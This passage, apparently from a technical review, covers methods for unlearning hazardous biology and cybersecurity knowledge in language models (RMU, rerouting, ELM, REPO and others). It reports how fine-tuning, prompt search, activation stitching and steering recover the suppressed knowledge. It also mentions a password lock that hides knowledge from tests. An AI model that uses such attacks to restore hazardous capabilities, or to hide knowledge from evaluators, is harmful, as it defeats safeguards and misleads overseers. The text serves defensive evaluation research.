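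Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the original representation's length. With the multiple set to 5, the target is five times as long as the vector it replaces at every layer. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score to 23.7% and its cybersecurity score to 26.5%, while their run of ordinary RMU lowered both to 28.8%. MMLU was also lower with Adaptive RMU, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%. The main benefit was in layers 11 to 31, where biology accuracy fell by a further 15.6% on average. A developer still has to find the multiple by trial, but no longer has to search again for each layer.

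A larger c also makes the displaced representations more alike. Suppose training leaves an error of length 3 at right angles to the target. The representation's cosine similarity with u is then 0.91 when c is 6.5 and 0.995 when c is 30. Dang and colleagues measured this similarity on the biology and cybersecurity forget sets and found that it moved towards 1 as c grew. WMDP scores fell faster and further with a larger c, but MMLU scores also fell significantly.

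This helps explain why RMU models write nonsense on hazardous subjects. When every token of a forget text has nearly the same representation at layer ℓ, the layers above receive almost no information about what the text said. Dang and colleagues found that the highest score Zephyr gave to any candidate next token was generally lower after RMU, which they interpreted as a loss of confidence.

### Why prompt searches fail against RMU

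The same uniformity obstructs GCG, the automated prompt search. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and works out how the attacker's loss would change with each token. It uses these gradients to shortlist replacements, tries them and keeps the best. If J is the attacker's loss, e_i encodes the i-th token and h is the representation at layer ℓ, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}$$

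Dang and colleagues assume that a well-trained RMU model computes h = c·u + ε for every token of a forget text, where ε is a small error. The vector c·u doesn't depend on the tokens. If ε is negligible, the second factor is close to zero, which makes the whole gradient close to zero. GCG then can't use the gradient to tell which token replacements would help.

The argument has a gap, because a small error can still change steeply. The function 0.01·sin(1000x), for example, never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Dang and colleagues derive the vanishing gradient from their assumption and cite the GCG test by Li and colleagues as indirect support. GCG extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, GCG produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre GPU. The test used just two prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

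Even if the gradient does vanish, only gradient-based search becomes ineffective. Some prompt might still work, particularly one that kept the model from processing the request as forget-set text.

Fine-tuning does not need this gradient at all, because it follows the gradient with respect to the weights. Take a simplified layer that computes h = Wa, where W is its weight matrix and a is the incoming activation. The gradient for W is

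$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\,a^{\top}$$

The factor that vanished for GCG does not appear here. In Zephyr, RMU leaves the layers before layer 5 and after layer 7 unchanged, so layer 5 still receives the original activations and the later layers can still use the representations they used to receive. Fine-tuning may only have to repair layers 5 to 7. RMU can therefore be easy to undo with training even when it is very hard to defeat with an optimised prompt.

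### Breaking the outputs of the MLPs

RMU and rerouting both apply their losses to a running total. Each layer's attention part and MLP add their outputs to a vector that passes from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead apply the loss to what each MLP produces, before the model adds it to the stream. If m is the current output of an MLP for a token and m_orig is the original model's output, their MLP-breaking loss is

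$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(m\cdot m_{\text{orig}})}{\bar{n}^2}$$

where n̄ is the average length of the original outputs, included so that later layers with longer outputs do not dominate.

Like the rerouting loss, a loss based on the dot product reaches zero when the new vector is at right angles to the old one. But rerouting uses cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the new vector, so training can lower the loss by lengthening that vector without removing the original. For example, adding the large perpendicular vector (40, −30) to an original output of (3, 4) gives (43, −26). Its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.10, although the original vector is still there in full. The dot product is still 25, so a loss based on it does not fall. Sondej and Yang observed that training on cosine similarity tends to lengthen activations, as Zou and colleagues had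 seen in their rerouted Llama-3. For the same amount of unlearning, training on the dot product damaged the model much less.

Sondej and Yang found that breaking the MLPs in layers 6 to 12 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B was most effective. By their measure, moving the loss from the residual stream to the MLP outputs improved the trade-off between unlearning and damage by 40%. The retain term still applies to the residual stream. The unlearning loss skips the special token that opens every text, because changing its representation would also disturb the model's processing of harmless texts.

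Of the losses tried on the model's output, the best lowered the raw score of the correct answer's tokens. It strongly prevented the model from producing the answer, but the model could still pick the right answer from a list. Losses on internal representations removed both abilities, which is one reason to prefer them when the aim is to suppress knowledge.

The choice of loss had little effect on how long the suppression lasted. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with MLP breaking on Llama-3.1-8B, using a filtered set of WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered the model's score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and MLP breaking lowered it to 27.3%. After fine-tuning on 80% of the facts, the two models scored 54.6% and 55.8%, respectively, on the other 20%. MLP breaking did much less harm to general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 61.8%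 compared with 52.8% for RMU and 65.1% for the original model. Both research groups made the suppression more durable only by also restricting the directions in which training could change the model.

### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves the destination as it is and makes the training conditions harder. While the model processes a forget text, an inner optimisation looks for a small change δ to its hidden activations that would make the forget loss as high as possible. The outer training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss in spite of that change:

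$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta,\delta)\right] + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here ρ limits the size of the change. Training against the worst nearby activations is meant to make the model resist untried prompts too, since a prompt can cause harm only through the activations it produces. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU in 2024. LAT could in principle be combined with the rerouting loss in the same way.

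Adding LAT to RMU did not help in a later comparison. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology with RMU alone and with RMU plus LAT, updating layers 5 to 7 in both cases. The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU alone reduced this to 26%, and the best of five prompt attacks raised it to 34%. With LAT added, the score was 32% before the attacks and 39% under the best one. The LAT model kept slightly more general ability, scoring 60% on MMLU against 59%, so it may have unlearned less. This was one comparison on one model, and better-tuned LAT might still improve RMU.

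### ELM: an output loss with adapters in early layers

Erasure of language memory (ELM) is a useful test of what counts as a representation-level method. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) put LoRA adapters in a model's early layers, where earlier research had located factual knowledge. ELM resembles RMU in this respect, but its training target is quite different.

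ELM uses the original model to estimate how an uninformed writer would continue a text. It runs the forget text after two different introductions, one presenting the writer as an expert in the hazardous subject, c₋, and the other as a novice, c₊. For a possible next token x, the target probability is

$$P_{\text{target}}(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{P(x\mid c_+)}{P(x\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first is a technical term, with a probability of 0.8 after the expert introduction and 0.1 after the novice one. The second is a vague word, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. With η at 1, the technical term's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.0625 and the vague word's becomes 0.5 × 0.9/0.2 = 2.25. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the technical term has a probability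 of about 2.7%.

The adapted model learns to match these target probabilities on forget text and the original model's probabilities on retain text. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues add a third loss that trains the model on fluent text generated from the same target. All three losses depend only on output probabilities, so ELM is an output-level method, even though its adapters are in early layers.

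ELM has the advantage of specifying what the model should write instead. On Zephyr-7B it removed about as much knowledge as RMU, with WMDP scores of 29.7% for ELM and 30.5% for RMU in biology, and 27.2% and 27.3% in cybersecurity. But ELM's answers on the erased subjects read more naturally. Gandikota and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a separate language model. Perplexity was 6.0 for the original Zephyr's text, 10.9 for ELM's and 24.8 for RMU's.

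ELM also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biology score much further than RMU did, to 32.2% compared with 46.2%. Much of that gap probably reflects how well each group tuned RMU, since Che and colleagues got RMU down to 26% on the same model.

### Making harmful text look harmless inside the model

Representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO) mixes the two kinds of loss. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues designed it to stop models writing toxic text (*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, 2026). Their training data pairs each prompt with one toxic continuation and one harmless one. Preference training normally uses such pairs to make the better answer more probable, but REPO uses them to make the two continuations hard to tell apart inside the model.

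To do this, it attaches a small neural network, the discriminator, to the model's final layer. The discriminator reads each token's representation and guesses which kind of continuation the token came from. It trains to guess correctly, while the language model trains to make it fail:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\;\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{disc}}(\theta,\phi)$$

Here θ and φ are the weights of the language model and the discriminator, and L_disc is the discriminator's error. The retain loss compares the trained model's output probabilities on harmless continuations with the original model's. Without this loss, training could raise the discriminator's error by reducing every representation to the same useless vector.

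The final layer suits the erasure loss because the model computes its next-token scores directly from that layer's representations. If toxic and harmless continuations had identical representations there, the model would predict the same next token after both. In practice, the loss only requires them to be similar enough that one discriminator cannot distinguish them. On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the average toxicity score on a set of general prompts from 0.51 to 0.24 with a one-layer discriminator and to 0.19 with a two-layer one. The one-layer discriminator evidently failed to detect some of the remaining difference between the representations.

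Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also fine-tuned each detoxified model on ten toxic examples. On GPT-2 Medium, the toxicity score was 0.513 originally, 0.206 after REPO and 0.294 after this fine-tuning, so ten examples undid about 29% of the improvement. They undid 52% for NPO and 67% for RMU. The model trained with rerouting went from 0.332 to 0.678, which made it more toxic than the original. On Gemma-2B, the rerouted model did not get worse, but rerouting had reduced its toxicity only from 0.486 to 0.412.

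These results are encouraging for REPO, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used small models and did not test it on hazardous knowledge. Toxicity is mostly a matter of style, so a toxic reply usually has a polite counterpart, but it is less clear what the harmless counterpart of a virology fact would be.

### The methods compared

The layer numbers in this table apply to the models named:

| Method | Where training sends harmful activations | Layers | Weights trained | What the retain term protects |
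|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting (Llama-3-8B) | At right angles to the original representation | Loss at 10 and 20, changes in 0–20 | LoRA adapters | Hidden representations |
| RMU (Zephyr-7B) | To a fixed vector, c·u | Loss at 7, changes in 5–7 | MLP weights | Hidden representations |
| RMU with LAT (Llama-3-8B) | To a fixed vector, despite perturbed activations | Changes in 5–7 | The layers' own weights | Hidden representations |
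| MLP breaking (Llama-3.1-8B) | At right angles to the original MLP output | 6–12 | MLP weights | The residual stream |
| REPO (GPT-2, Gemma-2B) | Among the representations of harmless text | Loss at the final layer | The model's weights and a temporary discriminator | Output probabilities |
| ELM (several models) | No internal target; the output should resemble a novice's | Changes in early layers | LoRA adapters | Output probabilities |

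Che and colleagues compared rerouting, RMU and ELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same biology forget set. They gave each method a score that would be 1 if the model fell to chance on WMDP's biology questions and lost no general ability. Rerouting scored 0.96, ELM 0.95 and RMU 0.84. Most of the points RMU lost were on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that makes up half of the score's measure of general ability.

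The ranking of the methods depended on the attack. After the best prompt attack, the rerouted model answered 28% of the biology questions correctly, the RMU model 34% and the ELM model 38%. When attackers could also alter activations or weights, the best attack raised these scores to 66%, 57% and 71%, respectively, compared with 70% for the original model.

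## Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

When Che and colleagues let attackers change the weights or activations of an RMU model, its score on hazardous biology rose from 26% to 57%. Either the attack made knowledge still in the weights usable again, or it taught the model something. The difference matters to a developer because anyone who finds a way to reach hidden knowledge can use it, but an attacker has to get removed knowledge from somewhere else.

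### Three ways to lack an answer

If a model fails to show a piece of knowledge, this means only that it gave no correct answer in the tests tried so far. Its weights may no longer contain the knowledge, or the model may never have learned it because the training text did not include it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine training the same model in a world where the founding year, and every text about it, was 1949. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody can tell from the unlearned weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

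$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after ordinary training and U is the unlearning process. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

By this standard, making a model give wrong answers does not remove its knowledge. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949, and unlearning trains the model to name the wrong year. Its accuracy is now 0%, but anyone who knows about the training can work out the right year from the wrong one. The weights still carry one bit of information about the answer, as much as before.

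A model that never learned a fact has no information about it. Unlearning could delete a fact but leave much else that would help the model relearn it. A later proof shows that having no information about a fact does not guarantee that a model will relearn it slowly.

A model can behave like one that never learned something and still relearn it faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean text and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until almost no difference remained. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model, trained to copy the oracle in the same way, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. Since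 the models' outputs matched, the difference in learning speed had to come from their weights.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into text. If the decoder does not use a concept, the output can contain almost no information about it. But the information in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone, and it stays above a fixed positive level whatever the decoder does. This account fits output-level unlearning best. RMU and rerouting change hidden representations, but they leave some layers untouched, and knowledge could survive there.

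### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning can hide an ability without deleting it, because it usually adds a small transformation, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of abilities that stay intact. They count a model as having an ability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right result, even if the model's output is wrong.

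In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often letters such as *a* occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred once more than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. Its accuracy at counting *a* collapsed. But after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still recover the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers.

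They also retrained the model to count *a* and compared it with a model that had never learned to. The retrained model needed about 3,000 steps to reach perfect accuracy and the other model about 4,500, a fairly modest difference. When the original training had included plenty of practice at counting *b*, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

A test on slightly more realistic models resembled unlearning more closely. Jain and colleagues took models trained on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist. They then fine-tuned these models to write twists again, alongside a control whose original training had contained no twists. The control and one of the fine-tuned models both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the control wrote twists in 31% of its stories and the fine-tuned model in 56%, and after 300 steps the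 figures were 44% and 69%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% to the fine-tuned model's 75%. The fine-tuned model's early lead, which only the comparison with the control reveals, is the sign that it had kept a hidden ability to write twists.

These models were tiny, and higher learning rates sometimes did damage the old ability. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied even smaller networks, with two layers and weights that a researcher can read directly. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of inputs, each standing for a concept. After gradient ascent, a network no longer detected the target concept at all, yet the weights that encoded it pointed in almost exactly their old direction (a cosine distance of 0.002 or less, where 0 means identical and 1 means at right angles). Fine-tuning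 on the other concepts alone restored detection in 46% of runs. They also trained fresh networks to imitate the original on the other concepts only. The weights of these networks did not resemble the old encoding, and the same fine-tuning never made them detect the target.

### The argument from recovery

Nobody can yet read a large model's weights this way, so researchers argue from what happens when they fine-tune it:

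1. The fine-tuning data do not contain the answers to the test questions.
2. The answers cannot be inferred from those data.
3. After fine-tuning, the model answers far more of the test questions correctly.
4. Therefore the weights still held the answers after unlearning.

Correct answers must come either from the new data or from the old weights, and the first two premises rule out the data, so the answers must come from the weights. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) explicitly assumes that the relearning data give no direct information about the test queries. Li and colleagues' check of RMU did not meet this requirement, because they fine-tuned on the forget set itself.

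### Unlearn everything, then retrain on part

Deeb and Roger designed their test to satisfy the first two premises. They start with a collection of independent facts, none of which can be worked out from the others. They unlearn the whole collection, fine-tune the model on some of the facts, and measure its accuracy on the held-out ones. If unlearning only made the model unwilling or unable to use facts of this kind, fine-tuning on some of them should make the rest accessible again. Held-out accuracy should stay near chance if unlearning removed the facts.

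They used four data sets:

| Data set | Facts to unlearn | How the model learned them | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | General educational web text |
| MMLU | Questions from five broad subject categories | Pretraining | Questions from five other categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | General educational web text |
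| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Extra fine-tuning | Questions from some MMLU categories |

Deeb and Roger could not use WMDP unmodified, because several of its questions cover the same fact in different words and others use one template to test a skill. They removed both kinds and kept 785 of 3,260 questions.

Each data set had five parts of 157 facts. Unlearning used all five parts, written as plain sentences. Fine-tuning then used four parts, written as multiple-choice questions, and the fifth served as the test. The reported accuracy is the best result from six learning rates, since a real attacker would also keep the best one, and is averaged over two choices of the held-out part. With so few questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

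Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B. They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, or by training the model on sentences that stated wrong answers. For the main results, they used versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material the model should keep.

Gradient difference and RMU cut accuracy on the unlearned facts substantially, while training on wrong answers cut it less. Fine-tuning then brought accuracy close to its original level on all three data sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger report this as a recovery rate, the held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning divided by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. The rate was at least 88% for every method on each of these data sets. The original model is fine-tuned too because practice with the question format can raise its score.

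On the Years data, fine-tuning brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

### Reading a recovery rate

A raw recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. Take a model that scores 60% originally, 28% after unlearning and 54% after fine-tuning on other facts. Assume that the same fine-tuning leaves the original at 60%. The raw recovery rate is

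$$\frac{54}{60} = 90\%$$

Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing gives

$$\frac{54-25}{60-25} = \frac{29}{35} \approx 83\%$$

If the original score were 60%, the 88% that Deeb and Roger report as their lower limit would be an adjusted rate of 79%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The adjustment matters much more at low rates. With the same original score, a model that guessed every answer would have a raw rate of 42% and an adjusted rate of zero.

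### Facts added by an extra training phase

For the invented birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little of the information had come back. After RMU, the recovery rate was again high.

Deeb and Roger suspect the cause is how the model learned the birthdays. If fine-tuning makes shallow changes, as Jain and colleagues found, unlearning a recently inserted fact may only have to reverse one of those changes, while a fact from pretraining may be connected to much else the model knows. A test on inserted facts, such as TOFU with its fictitious authors, would then make unlearning look more thorough than it is on the hazardous knowledge developers care about.

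This result replaced an earlier one, in which fine-tuning did recover the facts. The first version of the birthday data had mistakenly given some names two different birthdays. A reviewer's question exposed the error. In his online post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger notes that the overestimate has appeared in only one data set, though it was consistent across several runs.

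A reader of the post suggested another explanation, that the model has to memorise each birthday in isolation because the birthdays are random. This might make them easier to delete cleanly and leave no connections through which fine-tuning on some birthdays could restore others. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that the exact year of a historical event is also an isolated fact, and the Years data behaved like WMDP and MMLU.

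*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images. It compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. During unlearning, the model lost the added knowledge much more quickly. But as in the birthday experiment, the facts added late were also the invented ones, so either property could explain the faster loss. Separating the two explanations would require putting invented facts into the pretraining text.

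### Could the model have inferred the answers?

The premise that the answers cannot be inferred is hard to satisfy. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and so had no hidden knowledge of them to recover. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model pick the right option. An experimenter who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

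The remedy is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the ideal comparison is a model retrained without the forget set, which should not produce the forgotten content after the same fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger ran such a control for the birthdays. A Llama model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2%, only a little above chance. The high recovery after RMU on this data set could not have come from the other birthdays, so it is their cleanest evidence of hidden knowledge.

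The control was not possible for Years, MMLU or WMDP, because the model had learned those facts in pretraining and no copy trained without them was available. For these datasets, the argument depends on the choice of facts. It is strongest for Years, where the answer options can be as close together as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. It is weaker for WMDP, because filtering out similar questions does not remove every clue in the wording of the rest. Still, the original model received the same fine-tuning, and such clues would have to account for nearly all of the unlearned model's recovery.

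Another objection raised on Roger's post concerns related facts, such as those about Harry Potter. Even if a method removed all of them perfectly, the shape of the gap left behind might let the model recover them from a little text about Harry Potter. Roger replied that if fine-tuning could recover the knowledge this way, an attacker or a misaligned model might manage it too. The objection is much weaker for independent facts, because a model cannot recover an exact date from other facts unless something in its weights still determines it. However, the test does not apply to skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent parts, and much of what makes a model dangerous may be skills of this kind.

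### What counts as recovery

Whether fine-tuning restores an unlearned model's accuracy can depend on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored the same WMDP biology questions in two ways. The models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored on the probabilities of the letters A to D, but accuracy did not recover in the same way when scored on the average log probability of each answer's words, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. An attack that optimised a prompt showed a similar gap, with 53.9% of answers correct by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself.

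A model needs information about the answers to pick the right letter on unseen questions far more often than chance, so this does not show that unlearning removed that information. But it does limit what has come back, since a model may recognise a correct answer in a list without being able to state it, and an attacker usually needs the model to state it. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an experimenter who uses a different format may see less recovery than is possible.

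*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) rejects fine-tuning as a test because it changes the parameters and so examines a new model instead of the unlearned one. The paper changes only the prompt, and found that emphasising certain key words in it recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling varied answers did. This experiment is more relevant than fine-tuning for a model that people can only use through prompts. It is less relevant for open-weight models, which an attacker can also fine-tune, and it does not affect the inference about what the weights contained.

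*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was in unlearned models before fine-tuning them. The more accessible it had been, the more came back and the fewer steps this took (a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps). This relationship would be less expected if fine-tuning had simply taught the models the answers. The measure could not predict which individual facts would return. The paper suggests that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, and that fine-tuning on a few of them reopens it.

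### When accuracy does not return

If an attack recovers the knowledge, that is evidence that the model still had it, but a failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because the attack may have been too weak.

The difference between hidden and removed knowledge is clearest with prompts, which can fail to recover knowledge a model still has. RMU withstood an automated prompt search in the test by Li and colleagues, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, examples in the prompt and reduced numerical precision on a Yi-6B model unlearned by gradient ascent, and none restored any of the forgotten knowledge. The paper concludes only that these methods could not reach the information, which may still have been in the model.

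Fine-tuning can fail in the same way. Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could find facts that they knew were still present. They taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so unlearning didn't change the weights that stored them. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they had the model keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a different part of the model hides each fact.

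Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, deliberately created something close to that. They suggest that ordinary unlearning installs a single *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts, so fine-tuning on some of them also disables it for the rest. Their method unlearns the facts in stages. With two groups, A and B, it first suppresses A while training the model to keep B, and then suppresses both. The first stage should create an inhibitor for A alone, which fine-tuning on B should not disable.

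In a simple classification task, fine-tuning on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after staged unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since fine-tuning on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Staged RMU on Zephyr-7B also resisted recovery better than ordinary RMU. However, when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on running text instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by a further 10% on average for the better-protected groups, so fine-tuning on the questions had left some knowledge unrecovered.

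Roger describes a more worrying case, in which a developer might lock some of a model's knowledge behind a password and make the lock resist fine-tuning. The test would then indicate that the knowledge was absent, although anyone with the password could get it. Roger considers strong resistance to fine-tuning unlikely, and the test relies on that assumption.

### Stitching two models together

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by changing a model's activations without changing its weights. In *activation stitching*, two versions of a model, a donor and a receiver, process the same prompt. At one layer, the experimenter replaces the receiver's representations with the donor's, and the receiver's remaining layers finish the computation. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) used the original Zephyr-7B as the donor and three unlearned versions as receivers.

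The original model answered 65.0% of WMDP's biology questions correctly and the RMU version 30.3%. Inserting the original's representations after the first of RMU's three edited layers raised accuracy to 63.2%, with the other two edited layers still running. For ELM, which edited four layers, the representations had to be inserted later. Accuracy was 62.5% when only the last edited layer ran after the insertion. MMLU scores stayed roughly level in both cases.

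The recovery in the RMU model is unsurprising for the untouched later layers, but it shows that the two edited layers could not suppress the knowledge on their own. Sharma and Trivedi also caution that recovery does not show that the unlearned model kept the knowledge, because the activations inserted from the donor might contain the answers.

To test this, Sharma and Trivedi gave the donor the same question with the options reordered, so that the correct answer had a different letter. The stitched RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version 12.6% of the time. They conclude that the donor's activations supplied the answer. The experiment shows that the donor determines which letter comes out, but not whether the biology knowledge came from the donor or the receiver. Stitching replaces the representation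 of every token, including the options, so the receiver's later layers are in effect processing the donor's question and could be answering it using knowledge stored in those layers. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the last token or the last five, accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Their most useful evidence comes from an experiment with no donor model. They adjusted the RMU model's activations at one layer along a fixed direction, calculated only from that model's own activations. On 891 held-out biology questions, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9%, and the MMLU score did not fall. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The original model scored 65.0%, so the RMU model went from 15% to 60% of the original's margin above chance. The experiment used nothing from the original model and no further training, so at least this much knowledge was still in the unlearned weights. For ELM,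 accuracy rose from 24.1% to 39.4%. The effect on cybersecurity questions was much smaller, about two points for RMU and four for ELM.

A linear probe on the RMU model's activations identified the correct answer letter only 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the original model, so the probe would have missed most of this knowledge.

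## What fine-tuning experiments found

An unlearned model can still contain knowledge that it no longer shows. A developer publishing a model's weights also needs to know how much training would bring that knowledge back, and whether some unlearning methods resist this better than others. Most papers test one or two methods and use different attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, then tested each resulting model with the same eleven attacks.

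### Eight methods on one model

Five of the eight methods are rerouting, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, ELM and gradient difference. Of the other three, representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise. PB&J projects out the parts of the activations that matter most for the forget set and least for other text. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Every method used up to 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology forget set and as many from Wikipedia. Che and colleagues saved eight copies of the model during each training run, which gave 64 models. They added one more that TAR's developers had released.

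Five of the attacks change only the prompt. Each had to find one string that worked for every question, so that it could not succeed by forcing the model to give the correct letter on a particular question. The other six attacks tamper with the model: two perturb its activations, one prunes its weights, and three fine-tune it. Two of the fine-tuning attacks train on biology papers, one updating all the weights and the other a LoRA adapter. The third trains a LoRA adapter on unrelated Wikipedia text.

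To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one. W is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and U measures general ability, with half the weight on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice test. Dividing by the original model's margin above chance makes the ideal score 1.

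Rerouting lowered W by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26, and U by only about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. Gradient difference lowered W slightly further, to 0.25, but it also lowered U by about 0.38 because the model could no longer hold a conversation. The score for gradient difference is 0.17.

The table gives the best copy from each method. WMDP and MMLU figures are percentages, and MT-Bench is out of 10:

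| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
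| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The best tampering attack restored 40 of the 44 points that rerouting had removed. RMU lost the least to tampering among the models that could still hold a conversation, but the best attack on it restored 31 of 44 points.

Resistance to prompt attacks was a poor guide to resistance to tampering. The best prompt attack gained only one point against each of PB&J and RepNoise, while the best tampering attack gained 33 points against PB&J and 36 against RepNoise. A developer who tested only with prompts would have thought both methods were secure.

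TAR is the exception, since tampering raised its score by only eight points. But its MT-Bench score was 1.2, and Che and colleagues found that the model often had difficulty writing fluently. They consider its resistance unremarkable because a model this badly damaged may do poorly on any test, before or after an attack.

The best prompt attack raised the original model's score by five points, even though that model had no unlearning to undo, so a few of the points that other models gained from prompts may not be recovered knowledge. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so the gains of 30 or 40 points that it produced in other models can't be explained the same way.

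### How little training it took

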